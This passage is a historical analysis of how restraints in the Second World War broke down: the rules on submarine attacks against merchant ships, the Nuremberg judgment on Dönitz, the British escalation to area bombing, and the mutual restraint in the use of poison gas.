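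Rescues of this kind were common enough that Dönitz issued War Order 154 in late November or early December 1939 to stop them. Its last paragraph began "Do not rescue any men", in the translation quoted in the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Direct Examination of Doenitz*, and told captains to think only of their own boat and their next success. It also told them to ignore the weather and the distance to land, although under the Protocol these determined whether a lifeboat counted as a place of safety.

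### How much German doctrine explains

Legro attributes the German breach to military culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. Dönitz had rebuilt the submarine service around attacks on trade and taught his captains never to miss an opportunity. Their training covered so little about sparing ships that the navy had to issue instructions on the search procedure just before the war. The Royal Navy believed battleships decided wars at sea, and it looked down on the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. It trained submarine crews mainly to gather intelligence and, when they could, to attack warships.

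The first accidents of the German and British submarine services fit this contrast. Lemp, a German submarine commander, sank a liner, and a week later the British submarine *Triton* sank another British submarine, the *Oxley*, by mistake. Legro argues that each crew wrongly attacked the type of vessel it had trained to attack.

His best example is HMS *Salmon*. On 12 December 1939 this British submarine sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards and could have torpedoed it while submerged. Its captain surfaced instead and ordered the liner to stop for a search, but a German aircraft appeared and chased the *Salmon* away. The *Bremen* was in fact serving as a troopship, so the captain could lawfully have sunk it. He later reported that he had considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had stressed at the start of the war.

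The comparison supports the cultural explanation only weakly. Lemp had received similar orders, and he was one captain among many. The men who helped the crews of the *Bosnia* and the *Firby* belonged to the same service as Lemp and had the same training. Because he followed the rule, the captain of the *Salmon* lost his target and had to flee from an aircraft. Britain also had less to gain from breaking the rule, because its surface ships had already cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas. Legro replies that geography cannot explain the British attitude. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected to fight Japan, which depended heavily on sea trade, yet it never seriously considered a submarine blockade.

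The size of the German force is better evidence for Legro's view. Only a third of the twenty-six boats, eight or nine, could normally be on station, and Dönitz said he needed 300. Legro concedes that following the rules made the boats more vulnerable. But he points out that the navy expected no significant strategic advantage from breaking the rules at once, beyond a few easy sinkings before Britain organized its convoys. A government that weighed only the military gain would probably have waited until it had more submarines. Pressure from a navy that believed in this kind of war helps explain why Germany abandoned the rules so early.

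Doctrine does not explain why Germany abandoned the rules within seven months in the First World War, because its navy had neglected the submarine and the belief in using submarines against trade came largely from that campaign. Doctrine also does not explain which ships Germany spared in the Second World War. The orders of January 1940 exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships but removed protection from Greek ships around the British Isles, although surfacing beside an American freighter was no safer than surfacing beside a Greek one. Germany was still avoiding trouble with the countries whose hostility would harm it most, as it had after the attacks on the *Arabic* and the *Sussex*. Hitler's hope of avoiding a war with Britain, however, faded as the fighting went on, which removed one of his reasons for restraint.

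### The American order of 7 December 1941

The American case suggests that the rule could fail even where a navy did not believe in attacking trade with submarines. Legro groups the American navy with the British as one that ignored the submarine between the wars. Yet at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the U.S. Navy, ordered "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of Holwitt's book, gives the text and time of the order.

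The navy had settled on unrestricted submarine warfare before the Pearl Harbor attack, so the order was not a reprisal. For some thirty years it had planned to defeat Japan by blockade. Japan could not feed its people or run its industry without imports, and Holwitt argues that only submarines free of the prize rules could cut off those imports. Japan had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the Pearl Harbor attack, but Holwitt thinks Washington probably did not know this when it gave the order.

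*Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup, 2010), another review of the book, describes the final steps. In March 1941 Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted warfare in a memorandum based on research at the Naval War College. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the navy, rejected it. Stark kept the memorandum. He did not raise the matter with the State Department before the war because he knew it would never consent. He wrote to Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the fleet in the Philippines, and an officer travelled there to explain the plan in person. Hart therefore knew what to expect and sent his submarines out at once.

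Wisecup notes that no known document shows that the president or other civilian leaders took part in the decision. Holwitt finds this troubling because the Constitution puts the armed forces under civilian control and makes ratified treaties part of the law. In principle, then, civilian leaders had to approve this use of force, but Stark avoided a refusal by not asking them.

American submariners were unprepared to attack merchant ships without warning. Before the war, many of them believed that other navies could hunt them as pirates if they did so. One captain, Richard Voge, found the order to attack this way as startling as the Japanese attack and wrote that his service had prepared for an "ethical" war. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor carried written authorization in case anyone questioned what it was doing. In 1944 the navy reissued its legal manual with the old submarine rules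 still in it. Captains had to invent tactics as they went along, and their torpedoes did not work reliably until October 1943.

American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totaling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping. By early 1945 almost no oil from Southeast Asia was reaching Japan, and hunger was widespread. Holtzendorff had overestimated what Germany would gain by abandoning restraint, but the United States did gain a great deal, largely because Japan could not replace its ships and neglected to protect them.

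The navy did not replace the limit it had dropped with a narrower one. Slade Cutter, a successful submarine captain, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days with no survivors and decided to sink no more. When he asked his admiral, Charles Lockwood, for guidance, Lockwood told him to follow his conscience. Other captains went on attacking fishing boats. In January 1943 Dudley Morton, the most admired captain in the force, had his crew fire on the lifeboats and survivors of the transport *Buyo Maru*. He argued that an American could die for every soldier who reached the shore. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war, and 195 of them died in the sinking and its aftermath, along with 87 Japanese. Few captains followed his example, but nobody censured him. This fits Schelling's warning that states that cross one simple line may not find another in time.

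The American case is strong evidence that military advantage mattered more than doctrine, because the navy dropped the rule on its first day of fighting even though its submariners had trained for a different war. The evidence is imperfect because Germany had been sinking ships without warning for two years by then, which Holwitt thinks made the American decision easier. The American navy had also long believed in blockade, even if its submariners did not. Most plausibly, the rule was likely to fail wherever submarines could seriously damage an enemy's trade, and German doctrine made it fail sooner.

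### The judgment on Dönitz

At Nuremberg the prosecution charged Dönitz with waging unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the Protocol. It claimed that his submarines had attacked all merchant ships from the first day and that his appeals to international law were a disguise. The International Military Tribunal recorded his answer that his captains had started the war under a German prize ordinance copied almost word for word from the Protocol.

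The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg declined to hold Karl Dönitz guilty for his attacks on British armed merchant ships, given their guns, their radio reports of submarine sightings and their orders to ram. But Germany had also declared whole areas of sea to be operational zones and sunk neutral ships that entered them. The Tribunal found that Dönitz's order to sink neutral ships there violated the 1936 London Protocol, because the states that signed it had known about such zones from the First World War and had made no exception for them.

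The Nuremberg tribunal reached the same conclusion about rescue. The defence argued that aircraft had made it too dangerous for a submarine to stop and pick up survivors. Dönitz had some evidence for this. In September 1942 *U-156* sank the liner *Laconia*, which was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, and the submarine's captain called in other submarines to help save them. Bennett describes them towing lifeboats under Red Cross flags until an American bomber attacked them. Dönitz responded that month by ordering submarines not to rescue survivors.

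The judges accepted that the defence might be right about the danger but said this made no difference. Under the Protocol, a captain who could not rescue the crew was not allowed to sink the ship and had to let it "pass harmless before his periscope". On this reading, a submarine that could not safely surface had almost no lawful use against merchant ships. The judges found it unproven that Dönitz had ordered his men to kill survivors, though they called his orders ambiguous and deserving of the strongest censure.

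They then declined to punish him for these breaches and gave two main reasons. The Admiralty had announced an order on 8 May 1940, a month after Germany invaded Norway, to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific fleet, had also said in written answers that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

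Dönitz's lawyer had wanted to use those answers to prove that the German campaign was legal. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes him telling the court that they would show the American navy had interpreted the London rules exactly as the German navy had. The judges instead upheld the rule and found that Dönitz had broken it, but they did not base his sentence on the breach.

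## The bombing of cities, 1939 to 1945

The Nuremberg judges could compare Dönitz's orders with a treaty that Germany had joined, but they had no such treaty for air raids. The Allies charged nobody at Nuremberg with bombing cities. In September 1939 the warring governments had only promised to confine their bombing to military objectives. By February 1942 the morale of German civilians was Britain's main target, and in March 1945 American bombers burned about sixteen square miles of Tokyo in one night.

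In *The Road to Total War* (1969), a study for the American research organization RAND, Sallagar argues that leaders on both sides were reacting to immediate problems and often did not foresee where their responses would lead. The records of the British decisions largely support this, though some of the men involved knew what they wanted.

### What counted as a military objective

Nobody had settled what counted as a military objective. The draft Hague air rules listed them but bound no government. In 1938 a British committee under Sir William Malkin looked for terms that other countries might accept and got stuck on the definition. The Air Ministry used the meetings to argue that bombing arms factories, and the people who worked in them, was as legitimate as a naval blockade. By that argument, it is hard to say why a worker's house or the power station that supplies the factory should be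 safe.

When war broke out, Britain's bombing rules were strict. Crews could attack only military objectives they could identify, and had to avoid harming civilians through negligence. Officials drafting the instructions considered it illegal to bomb a populated area "in the hope of hitting a legitimate target". The Air Ministry also considered it illegal to bomb targets that crews could barely make out through cloud or at night.

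Britain lost little by following these rules at first. Bomber Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that would have to attack Germany, had 488 aircraft, many of them light bombers with a short range. Its commander had warned in 1938 that trying to bomb Germany "might end in major disaster". In April 1940 Richard Peirse, deputy head of the Air Staff, which directed the RAF, still expected the Germans to hit back with four times the weight of bombs. He thought it foolish to provoke them unless Britain could promise decisive results.

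The rules also assumed that crews could see what they were bombing. In two daylight actions over the North Sea in December 1939, the Germans destroyed half the British bombers sent out. Aircraft dropping leaflets over Germany at night had suffered few losses, so Bomber Command began to switch to night operations. It made its first attack on a land target on 19 March 1940, in answer to a German raid on the naval anchorage at Scapa Flow. The Air Staff chose a seaplane base at Hörnum, on the island of Sylt, because no civilians lived near it. Forty-one crews reported that they had found and bombed the base, but photographs showed no damage.

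### From Warsaw to the Ruhr

Germany planned a massed raid on Warsaw for the first day of the war but cancelled it, and historians disagree about whether bad weather or Roosevelt's appeal was the reason. Other raids went ahead, including one on Wieluń, a town of little or no military value. On 25 September, while Polish troops still held Warsaw, the German air force, the Luftwaffe, bombed the city heavily with explosives and incendiaries. Germany defended the attack on the grounds that Warsaw was fortified and the Hague rule of 1907 protected only undefended towns. Legro notes that historians still argue over whether the attack was permissible on those grounds or simply a terror raid.

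Early in September, the Polish government asked Britain to bomb Germany. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, refused because he did not want to provoke German raids on British towns. In October his government decided that the RAF would "take the gloves off" if German aircraft began killing large numbers of civilians. German aircraft had arguably done so already in Poland, so the condition seems to have meant civilians in Britain and western Europe.

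British planners were meanwhile preparing to answer a German offensive in the west by bombing the Ruhr, which they thought contained about 60 percent of Germany's vital industry. They expected heavy casualties among women and children. According to a British paper of October 1939, some earlier German act of a similar kind would have to justify the attack. Air Commodore John Slessor, the RAF's director of plans, worried that Britain might miss the best moment if it waited for one. The planners therefore knew, seven months before it happened, what kind of event would allow them to bomb the Ruhr.

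Germany invaded France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940, and Winston Churchill replaced Chamberlain that day. On the night of 11–12 May, thirty-seven British bombers attacked industrial and transport targets in the Rhineland town of Mönchengladbach. They killed four people, one of them an Englishwoman who lived there. The War Cabinet was still debating daily whether to allow such raids, and it is uncertain who decided on this one. The historian H. W. Koch has suggested that Bomber Command acted on its own authority. Legro finds the evidence inconclusive and allows that the raid may have been an accident. When the air minister told the Cabinet about further raids on the night of 14–15 May, his colleagues showed little irritation, which suggests that somebody had approved a limited operation by then.

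On 14 May German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while Dutch and German officers were negotiating the city's surrender. A recall signal reached only some of the aircraft. About 850 people died, but reports at the time put the number at 30,000. Dutch troops were defending Rotterdam, so Germany could argue, as it had for Warsaw, that it had bombed a defended city. In London the raid looked like the start of the terror bombing that the British had expected since the war began.

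The War Cabinet authorized attacks east of the Rhine the next day. It acted because of what it believed about Rotterdam and because the German army had just broken through the French lines at Sedan. Nearly a hundred bombers set out that night for oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, but only twenty-four crews claimed to have found them.

The narrow wording of the Anglo-French declaration of September 1939 applied until the Cabinet allowed targets "as closely related as possible to purely military establishments". An oil refinery clearly fits that description, but the wording could also be stretched to cover a town full of factory workers. Sallagar describes the earlier limit as the last identifiable firebreak, the last line that either side could have recognized as a place to stop. In Sallagar's view, ministers missed the gravity of the change because they believed they could stop the escalation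 whenever they chose.

### One raid ignored, another answered

Germany had made its restraint conditional on British restraint, so by its own terms it could now retaliate. It did not, although the SS security service was reporting the British raids. According to one of his generals, Hitler thought someone had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the RAF had acted on its own. Legro contrasts this with August, when Germany made the mistake.

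On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot their targets, aircraft factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London, and bombed the capital. They did little damage and killed four people. Hitler, who had forbidden attacks on London, was so angry that he had the crews transferred to the infantry. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about a hundred British bombers set out for Berlin.

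Legro attributes the difference to the two air forces' beliefs. The Luftwaffe was formally independent but shared the German army's view of war, and it planned to prioritize destroying enemy air power and supporting the army and navy over attacking the enemy's economy. It required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range bombing. The RAF had taught since the First World War that bombers could win a war by themselves. Hugh Trenchard, who led it through the 1920s, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, and he kept on only officers who agreed with him. Legro argues that an air force with such beliefs will treat an enemy's mistake as a reason to start bombing cities.

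But the two incidents differed in more than the air forces involved. In May Germany was winning in France and needed its bombers there, while in August Britain was fighting alone and expecting an invasion. Hitler also hoped for a peace settlement with Britain. Legro accepts that this partly explains German restraint, but objects that after July, when Britain had plainly refused to settle, the Luftwaffe still had orders to use terror bombing only in retaliation. *The Battle of Britain*, an account by the British defence institute RUSI, complicates the view that the Luftwaffe was tied to the army. Hitler and the other German services regarded the Luftwaffe as the main instrument for defeating Britain in 1940, and a directive of 1 August ordered it to defeat the RAF "with all means at its disposal".

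In Berlin the British had also struck a capital, whereas Mönchengladbach was an industrial town near the border. On 7 September, after further British raids on Berlin, the Luftwaffe began the Blitz, the night bombing of London and other cities that killed more than 40,000 people by the following May. The Luftwaffe's doctrine and training had not changed since the spring. Both governments may have seen the bombing of a capital as a clear threshold, which the restriction to "military objectives" had never been.

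Sallagar doubts that the raids on Berlin caused the Blitz. He argues that Hitler had been saving the bombing of cities as a final blow against an enemy already near defeat. By September Hitler had postponed his invasion of Britain several times and was starting to look ridiculous, and destroying London offered a way out. On this reading, the British raids gave him an excuse for something he would have done anyway. Sallagar adds that British leaders expected Germany to share their idea of reprisal as a proportionate response, but German leaders used the word for whatever they wanted to do.

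### Why Churchill chose Berlin

Churchill may simply have believed that the Germans had bombed London on purpose. Legro thinks there was good reason to suspect an accident, since nobody would open a campaign against a capital with twelve aircraft. A claim that the British knew from intercepted messages that Hitler had put London off limits rests on one uncorroborated interview. There is firmer evidence that Churchill was already considering an attack on Berlin. On 20 July he asked about bombing it if the Germans attacked London, and he gave 1 September as a planning date. He saw advantages in waiting for longer nights and the new Stirling heavy bomber. He discussed the idea with Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, that day and again on 17 August.

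These documents fit a plan for retaliation about as well as a search for a pretext. Legro concedes that the available evidence does not easily settle the question, and he cites no record of what Churchill believed about the German raid on the day he ordered the reply.

The Luftwaffe was wearing down Fighter Command, the force defending Britain, by attacking its airfields. In 1966 the political scientist George Quester argued that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London instead of the airfields. The Luftwaffe did switch to London, and Fighter Command did recover, but that is weak evidence that Churchill intended it. Legro finds little direct support for the theory and cites Sallagar's objection that Fighter Command was in much better shape on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

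Another argument is that Britain had few other means of attack. Germany had driven the British army off the Continent, and the Chiefs of Staff did not expect the army to return until blockade and bombing had weakened the German economy. On 8 July Churchill wrote that he could see no way through without "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". This explains why Britain bombed Germany at all, but not why it chose Berlin that week. Legro points out that Britain could also have used the bombers against the invasion ports or in the war at sea.

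Legro argues that the RAF had shaped Churchill's view of his options. At the end of the First World War, Churchill had doubted that terrorizing civilians could bring victory, and on 7 May 1940 he opposed unrestricted bombing because Germany had the stronger air force. As prime minister he heard constantly from air officers who wanted to attack, and their intelligence reports exaggerated the effect of the first raids on German morale.

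The exchanges of the following weeks only partly fit this account. Churchill suggested that Bomber Command should spread its bombs as widely as possible over German cities, and the Air Staff resisted. On 5 September Peirse told Churchill that British bombing worked because it was planned, whereas German night bombing was sporadic. Portal's view was closer to Churchill's. On 11 September he proposed naming twenty German towns by radio and bombing one of them indiscriminately after each indiscriminate German raid on a British town. If the government did not want to announce this, he suggested bombing Essen, because the whole town could in practice count as a military objective. The RAF was therefore divided about bombing towns, and at this point the prime minister was pressing its headquarters to bomb more widely.

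### The Butt Report

Portal's reasoning was based as much on the difficulty of hitting targets as on revenge. In July the Air Staff had given him ten targets in the German aircraft industry. He replied that average crews could reliably find only three of them by moonlight. Most of the ten were in thinly populated country, so a bomb that missed would hit nothing of value, whereas a bomb that missed a factory in a town would still do damage. His argument was about efficiency, but it made civilian deaths around a target part of the benefit of bombing rather than a reason against it.

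Portal became head of the RAF in October 1940, and on 30 October the Air Staff ordered heavy attacks on towns whenever conditions did not suit raids on oil plants. The first bombers were to start fires and later ones were to aim at the flames, a method copied from the Germans. In a draft of this order, Bomber Command was to choose towns partly by the importance of the "military objectives" in them, but someone crossed out the word "military".

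Officially, precise attacks on oil plants still came first. In August 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, tested whether crews could carry them out. At the request of Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, he examined more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken on night raids in June and July. Of the crews who reported attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the Ruhr the figure was one in ten, and on moonless nights one in fifteen. Of all the aircraft sent out, including those whose crews did not claim to have attacked, about one in five had come within five miles of the target.

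Peirse, who had taken over Bomber Command, found this hard to believe. His senior staff officer objected that the weather had been unusually bad and that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least. But Peirse himself had estimated the previous October that one aircraft in five found its target on long flights and one in three on short ones. Churchill called the report a very serious paper and asked Portal for proposals.

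Bomber Command could not return to daylight bombing, because British fighters lacked the range to escort its bombers over Germany and Portal did not believe that long-range fighters could match short-range ones. It could improve its navigation only slowly. Sallagar observes that the remaining way to avoid indiscriminate bombing was to stop the offensive. British leaders ruled that out for political and strategic reasons, and because they feared prolonging the war. The Air Staff therefore looked for targets large enough for bomber crews to hit.

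### The area bombing directive

Area bombing means attacking a whole city district instead of a particular military target. The Air Staff estimated how much of it would be needed by using the German raid on Coventry in November 1940 as a unit of measurement. The Luftwaffe had dropped about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. The planners calculated that activity in the city had fallen by 63 percent the next morning and had taken thirty-five days to recover. They supposed that six raids on that scale in six months would put a town beyond recovery. Destroying forty-three German towns, with 15 million inhabitants, would take 4,000 bombers.

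Portal sent the plan to Churchill in September 1941 and suggested that such a force could break Germany in six months. He compared the plan to the "air control" of colonial territories, in which the RAF had bombed villages and herds until rebels submitted. The historian Richard Overy stresses this background because most of the officers who later ran the bombing of Germany had served in such campaigns. Churchill replied that bombing might well not decide the war and that its effects so far had been greatly exaggerated, but he let the policy continue.

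On 14 February 1942 the Air Staff directed Bomber Command to focus on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. It put Essen first, followed by Duisburg, Düsseldorf and Cologne. All four were within range of a new radio navigation aid, which the Air Staff expected to work for six months at most before the Germans jammed it. The list of other towns included Lübeck, which was relatively unimportant but would burn easily. The next day Portal asked his deputy to make sure that Bomber Command understood that "the aiming points are to be the built-up areas", not the dockyards or aircraft factories. Arthur Harris, the commander now most closely associated with the policy, took up his post a week later.

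The Defence Committee, the group of ministers and service chiefs that supervised strategy, accepted area bombing in principle in 1941 but never ruled on the new policy. Churchill approved a return to full bombing of Germany, and the directive went out the same day. In March 1942 Cherwell estimated that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. The scientist Henry Tizard answered that too few bombs would hit the towns to be decisive, but, as in Berlin in 1916, the critic did not challenge the principle.

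| Date | What British bombers could attack | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1939 | Military objectives that crews could identify | The starting rule |
| 15 May 1940 | Oil and railway targets east of the Rhine | Rotterdam and the German breakthrough in France |
| 4 June 1940 | Anything lit up or otherwise identifiable, if crews could not find oil plants or aircraft factories | Oil plants were hard to find at night |
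| 21 September 1940 | Berlin, although it contained no targets in the main bombing plans | To disrupt industry and civilian life, two weeks into the Blitz |
| 30 October 1940 | Towns, when conditions did not suit attacks on oil | To damage morale |
| 14 February 1942 | Built-up areas, as the main aim | Better navigation, and no other way to attack Germany directly |

Each row in the table is a fairly small step from the one above it. In its order of 4 June, the Air Staff still insisted that night bombing must not "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action", and it was probably sincere. Sallagar concludes that by 1942 the government was approving what its bombers were already doing. Because the original promise set no clear threshold, nobody ever had to propose breaking it. An officer only had to show that bombing the next target was not much worse than bombing the last, or no worse than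 what the Germans had done.

German raids explain only some of these steps. Rotterdam and the Blitz made it much easier to justify bombing towns, but the changes of June 1940 and February 1942 came mainly from Bomber Command's trouble hitting anything smaller. By the time of the February directive, the Blitz had been over for nine months and much of the Luftwaffe was in Russia, so fear of retaliation had weakened just as the policy hardened. A side may also drop a rule because it cannot fight effectively while obeying it, a pressure the repeated game does not include. Overy finds that pressure in all the major bombing campaigns of the war, together with impatient politicians, air forces anxious to justify their share of resources, and moral limits that slowly wore away.

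### Hamburg and Tokyo

Bomber Command ordered the attack on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 with the stated aim of destroying the city. On the night of 27–28 July, incendiaries started fires that merged into a firestorm, which drew in air at hurricane force. The raids that week killed more than 30,000 people. With better navigation and many more heavy bombers, Harris's crews were by then carrying out the 1942 directive as its drafters had hoped.

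American air officers had believed in precise daylight bombing and began the campaign against Japan with it. From November 1944 their bombers flew high over aircraft factories, where cloud and very strong winds scattered the bombs. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the force in January 1945, was under pressure from Washington to show results. He sent the bombers in low, at night, with incendiaries. On 9–10 March they burned a crowded working-class part of Tokyo and killed more than 80,000 people. The Americans argued that the district was a military objective because small workshops among the houses supplied Japan's arms factories.

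The British took twenty-one months to go from bombing oil plants in the Ruhr to aiming at built-up areas. The Americans made a similar change over Japan in less than four months, against an enemy whose bombers could not reach American cities.

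## Poison gas, 1915 to 1945

The Chemical Warfare Service, the American army branch that produced incendiaries for the bombing campaigns, also made poison gas. By June 1945 American planners had drafted a gas offensive that would begin by dropping more than 56,000 tons of gas bombs on Japanese cities in fifteen days, according to openDemocracy. The United States never carried out the plan. Officials in London, Washington and Berlin proposed using gas during the war, but every proposal was rejected. Fear of retaliation explains many of the rejections, but not all.

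### What gas did in the First World War

Germany began large-scale gas warfare on the Western Front on 22 April 1915, although it had ratified the Hague conventions of 1899 and 1907, which banned poisoned weapons. Near Ypres in Belgium, its troops opened 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry 168 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* recounts that the defenders fled and left a gap more than four miles wide, but German soldiers refused to advance into the cloud. *Proliferation of Chemical Warfare* (Weekly, 1988) dates the Allied retaliation with gas to September. Germany could therefore use lethal gas for about five months without facing it in return, an advantage that no major power could count on in 1939.

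Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It is an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs and soaks through clothing, so a mask alone was no longer enough protection. The British army suffered about 20,000 gas casualties in the 27 months before mustard gas was introduced and more than 160,000 in the 16 months after. Total gas casualties among the main belligerents reached nearly 1.3 million.

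The Foreign Policy Research Institute puts deaths at under 5 percent of the men exposed to gas, and the British army estimated that 70 percent of its gas casualties were back on duty within a few weeks. Artillery killed far more soldiers, but gas frightened them more because it sank into the dugouts that protected them from shells. It frightened civilians because aircraft might one day drop it on cities.

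Many officers also disliked gas because the wind could blow it back on their own men. According to the U.S. Army's official history, *The Chemical Warfare Service* (Kleber and Birdsell, 1966), one American operations officer demanded a written assurance that gas supporting his corps would not cause a single friendly casualty.

### Victims who could not reply

After Italy invaded Ethiopia in late 1935, its aircraft dropped bombs filled with mustard gas. Later, groups of nine to fifteen aircraft sprayed it as a liquid over soldiers, villagers, cattle and rivers. Most Ethiopian soldiers fought barefoot and without protective clothing, and they could not retaliate with gas.

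Japan used gas in China from 1937. By 1939 the Chinese had reported 886 attacks, and their protests to the League of Nations had brought no help. Weekly calls the Japanese use extensive, but in *Holding Their Breath*, a 2024 book review in EuropeNow, the historian Richard Overy calls it occasional.

Germany used poison gas to murder millions of prisoners in its camps, most of them Jews. The British politician Julian Lewis argues in *Churchill and Gas* (2013) that the Nazis gassed Jews but not enemy armies because only the armies could retaliate. This explains why the Nazis' restraint in battle did not extend to the camps, though not why they set out to kill the Jews. Some Americans petitioned Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped. The historian Barton Bernstein reports in *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (American Heritage, 1985) that the Joint Chiefs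 of Staff decided the matter was outside their responsibility.

Germany overlooked small breaches against its own troops. In September 1939 Polish soldiers defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, causing several German casualties, some fatal. The German command assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds. Their superiors concluded that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and took no action. Legro attributes this restraint to the German army's dislike of gas. But Germany was also winning both campaigns with fast-moving columns that contaminated ground would have slowed, so it had little use for gas at the time.

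### How ready the belligerents were

Bernstein gives wartime poison gas production for four countries, which together made about 250,000 tons, compared with almost 200,000 tons for all the great powers in the First World War. The last column of the table draws mainly on Kleber and Birdsell.

| Country | Gas produced (tons) | Main weakness in a gas war |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | Small stocks near the fighting |
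| Germany | 70,000 | Little protective clothing, and railways under Allied bombing |
| Britain | 40,000 | Crowded cities within German range |
| Japan | 7,500 | Unprepared civilians, and American control of the air |

These totals are a poor guide to what a country could have done on a given day. The Chemical Warfare Service received about $1.5 million a year until the mid-1930s and $1 billion in 1942, but most of what it made stayed in the United States. From late 1943 American air forces in Europe held enough gas bombs for fourteen days, and the forces in the southwest Pacific had enough for five. Germany had few gas troops and little gas when the war began. In Britain, *Anti-Gas Defence*, a January 1941 report, found the army's protective equipment in good order but the supply of gas shells well short of what it needed. Whatever its moral views, no government could have sustained a gas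 war for long in the first two or three years.

### Britain's invasion plan of 1940

On 15 June 1940, as France collapsed, General John Dill, the head of the British army, proposed that Britain use gas first if the Germans landed. Troops crowded on a beach would make a splendid target, he wrote, and aircraft could spray them at very short notice. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, later printed long extracts from the secret exchange that followed. The director of home defence objected that Britain would gain "a minor tactical surprise" but lose the moral advantage of keeping its pledges, and that German retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. Major General Henderson, Dill's chief of staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

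Churchill agreed with Dill. On 30 June he wrote that Britain need not wait for the Germans to use gas first, because they would certainly use it if they thought it would help them. Factories in Cheshire went to full production, and the RAF assembled twelve squadrons to spray the beaches.

By 28 September he had settled on a stricter rule: "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply". The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes him and sets out how the reply would work. If the Germans used gas on British civilians during an invasion, the RAF would still aim its own gas mainly at landing beaches, ports and airfields, where it would do the most military good. Waiting for the enemy to go first would delay the reply, because crews would need about twelve hours to fit their spray equipment.

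Nobody can know whether the September rule would have survived a German landing, because Germany never invaded and Churchill never had to decide. Dill's critics, who feared retaliation and wanted Britain to keep its word, may have influenced him.

### The warnings of 1942 and 1943

American leaders disagreed about whether to announce a policy. Soon after Pearl Harbor, the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wanted to declare that the United States would observe the ban on gas even though it had never ratified the Geneva Protocol. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought a declaration would start a public argument, delay production and make the country look weak. He wrote that only the fear of retaliation would deter the enemy and that the best course was "to keep our mouths tight shut".

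Stalin feared that Germany was about to use gas on the Eastern Front, and on 10 May 1942 Churchill announced in a broadcast that Britain would treat such an attack as if it had been made on Britain. He threatened to use Britain's growing air superiority to spread gas warfare across Germany. The Germans answered that Churchill was inventing an excuse to use gas first, and promised "a fearful revenge" if he did (von Hippel (2022)). The following April, after hearing a rumour from Spain, Churchill offered Stalin a second warning to Germany, according to a telegram listed by the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

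This promise alarmed the British chiefs of staff. Britain could not check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, so a false or mistaken report might have committed Britain to a gas war over its own cities. Legro takes the chiefs' reaction as evidence that the British services had little wish to use gas.

In June 1942 Roosevelt warned Japan that if it went on using gas against China, the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure". Kleber and Birdsell judge that swift retaliation would have been impossible because the forces overseas had so little gas. Reports of Japanese gas attacks kept arriving, but Roosevelt and his advisers attributed the attacks to local commanders and did nothing. The British army also had good evidence from China in 1942, and ignored it because India was vulnerable to gas. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the British chiefs of staff still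 would not accept that Japan had used gas.

Using gas was therefore less certain to bring retaliation than it seemed. Soldiers who breathe mustard gas know it has been used, but a distant government can choose not to believe them. Roosevelt's threat to retaliate did not stop Japan from gassing Chinese troops, and he did not want to carry it out.

Roosevelt's pledge of June 1943 never to use gas first had more effect on his own side. Bernstein finds that Roosevelt's known opposition discouraged American planners from seriously studying first use, so they seldom began work on proposals that might have made him reconsider. He had opposed chemical weapons before the war, calling their use inhuman when he vetoed a 1937 bill to rename the Chemical Warfare Service.

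### What Hitler heard about Allied gas

Germany had nerve agents, a weapon the Allies knew nothing about. In December 1936 the chemist Gerhard Schrader made the first one, tabun, while looking for insecticides. It had almost no smell, entered the body through the lungs or skin, and killed laboratory animals within about fifteen minutes. Two years later he made sarin, which was ten times as toxic. A large plant in Silesia was producing nerve agent by 1942.

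Several of Hitler's closest associates, including Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, urged him to use gas. In May 1943 he discussed it with Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company that had developed tabun. Ambros advised against striking first because the Allies could make more gas than Germany. Hitler accepted that this might be true of the older gases, but said that only Germany had tabun. Ambros answered that the Allies also knew about tabun and could make more of it than Germany could.

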